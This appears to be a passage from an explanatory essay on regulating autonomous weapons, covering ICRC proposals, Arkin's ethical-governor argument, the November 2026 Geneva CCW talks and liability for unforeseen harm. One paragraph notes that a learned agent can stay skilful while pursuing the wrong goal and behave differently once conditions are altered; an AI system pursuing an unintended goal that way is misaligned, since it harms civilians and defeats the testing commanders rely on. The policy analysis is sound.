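The ICRC wants the autonomous weapons that it would still allow to be limited in area, duration and number of attacks, and used only where no civilians are nearby. These weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank's status is much less likely to change than a bus's.

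The evidence supports part of the case for a ban. A learned agent can stay skilful while pursuing the wrong goal, and a clean test record is little evidence of how it will behave when someone deliberately alters the conditions. But most learned drone controllers stay fixed in flight, so the concern about weapons that change after launch does not apply to them. Armies also already use artillery whose shells scatter unpredictably within a known pattern, though engineers may know a learned weapon's pattern of errors only for the conditions they tested. The case for a ban is therefore strong for a drone that searches a city, and weaker for one with a fixed policy that is allowed to attack only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

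### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon, whatever its software, and requires commanders to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality and to take precautions. On this view, someone who launches a drone without good reason to expect a lawful result has broken the rules, and a new treaty might ban useful weapons without making that duty any clearer.

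The ICRC says that many of the limits it wants should already result from a rigorous legal review of a new weapon, but that states disagree about what existing law requires. A review also has to predict how the weapon will behave, and a change to its learned targeting software may require a new review. So although states already have a duty to review new weapons, two armies could examine the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

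Existing law did not prevent the Zaporizhzhia strike on a petrol station, but a treaty that Russia refused to join might not have prevented it either. A clear ban could still affect manufacturers and other armies. The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone used such weapons in battle. It is probably too late to do the same with autonomous drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier. The drones' maker said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

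### Arkin's frightened soldier

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure at a window may shoot out of fear, anger or exhaustion. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait for better evidence, even if they risk losing the robot. It could also record what happened, and perhaps report abuses by the soldiers around it. Arkin expects such a machine to do better than people in particular circumstances, though not perfectly.

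Human soldiers do fail, as when a Ranger platoon fired on its own men. But a drone has to recognise surrender, injury and civilian status at least as well as a person does, and there is little evidence that it can. Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that recognised bystanders well but still marked targets close to them.

A fair comparison between drones and soldiers would be difficult to arrange. If soldiers wrongly attacked a protected person in 1% of comparable encounters, a drone would need about 300 encounters without such a mistake to support the claim that it does better. Actors in an exercise can raise their hands, but they cannot reproduce everything that frightened civilians do in a real battle.

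Many drones are better compared with a remote pilot than with a frightened soldier on the ground. The pilot is in no immediate danger and can also wait. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest where a machine would replace troops under fire, or where nobody could respond in time. It gives much less reason to remove a remote operator who has a good picture of the situation and a working link.

### Geneva, November 2026

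Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group's draft for the 2026 review conference included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a call for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation, but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to things that are military by nature.

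There was wide support for going further. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The chair's proposal would have given states 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft treaty.

But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the final night in Geneva. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

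The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, an expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents whose objections weakened the agreement.

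*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The result keeps the talks going, but it doesn't oblige any army to change how it tests or limits a weapon. Existing law and national policies, such as the American Directive 3000.09, still apply.

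### Who answers for harm nobody foresaw

An armed drone could pass every test, take off within its limits and then kill a family because of an error nobody expected. Some lawyers hold that the commander remains responsible for the weapon's effects and for the precautions taken before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that international criminal law requires intent connected to a particular attack. A court would therefore be unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed in an unforeseeable way after losing contact.

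Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. A state may owe compensation for unlawful harm by its forces even if no individual had criminal intent, but compensation does not punish anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Commanders know the most about the battlefield, but they cannot tell when a weapon is operating outside the range of conditions it was trained in unless the company, which knows the most about the training, discloses that range.

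Deciding what people should have foreseen is harder. The delivery drone's operator could hardly have predicted that a flood would turn this playground into a field hospital, but anyone could have predicted that the use of some site on the route would eventually change, and the operator could have arranged for the town to report it. The ICRC leaves accountability outside its paper, but it expects the users of autonomous weapons to allow for "all reasonably foreseeable" changes between launch and strike. Courts would still have to decide how specific that foresight must be.

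If companies were liable only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason not to test. A company that searched for failures and found one in strong gusts would be liable for the next accident in a gust, while a company that never looked could say it hadn't known of the danger. To avoid this, the rule would also have to cover dangers that careful testing would have found.

It would also need evidence of what the drone did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts the link, it may be impossible to tell what the drone saw or attacked. A flight recorder could help, but only if it survives and investigators can read it, as they could with the computer module after the Zaporizhzhia strike.
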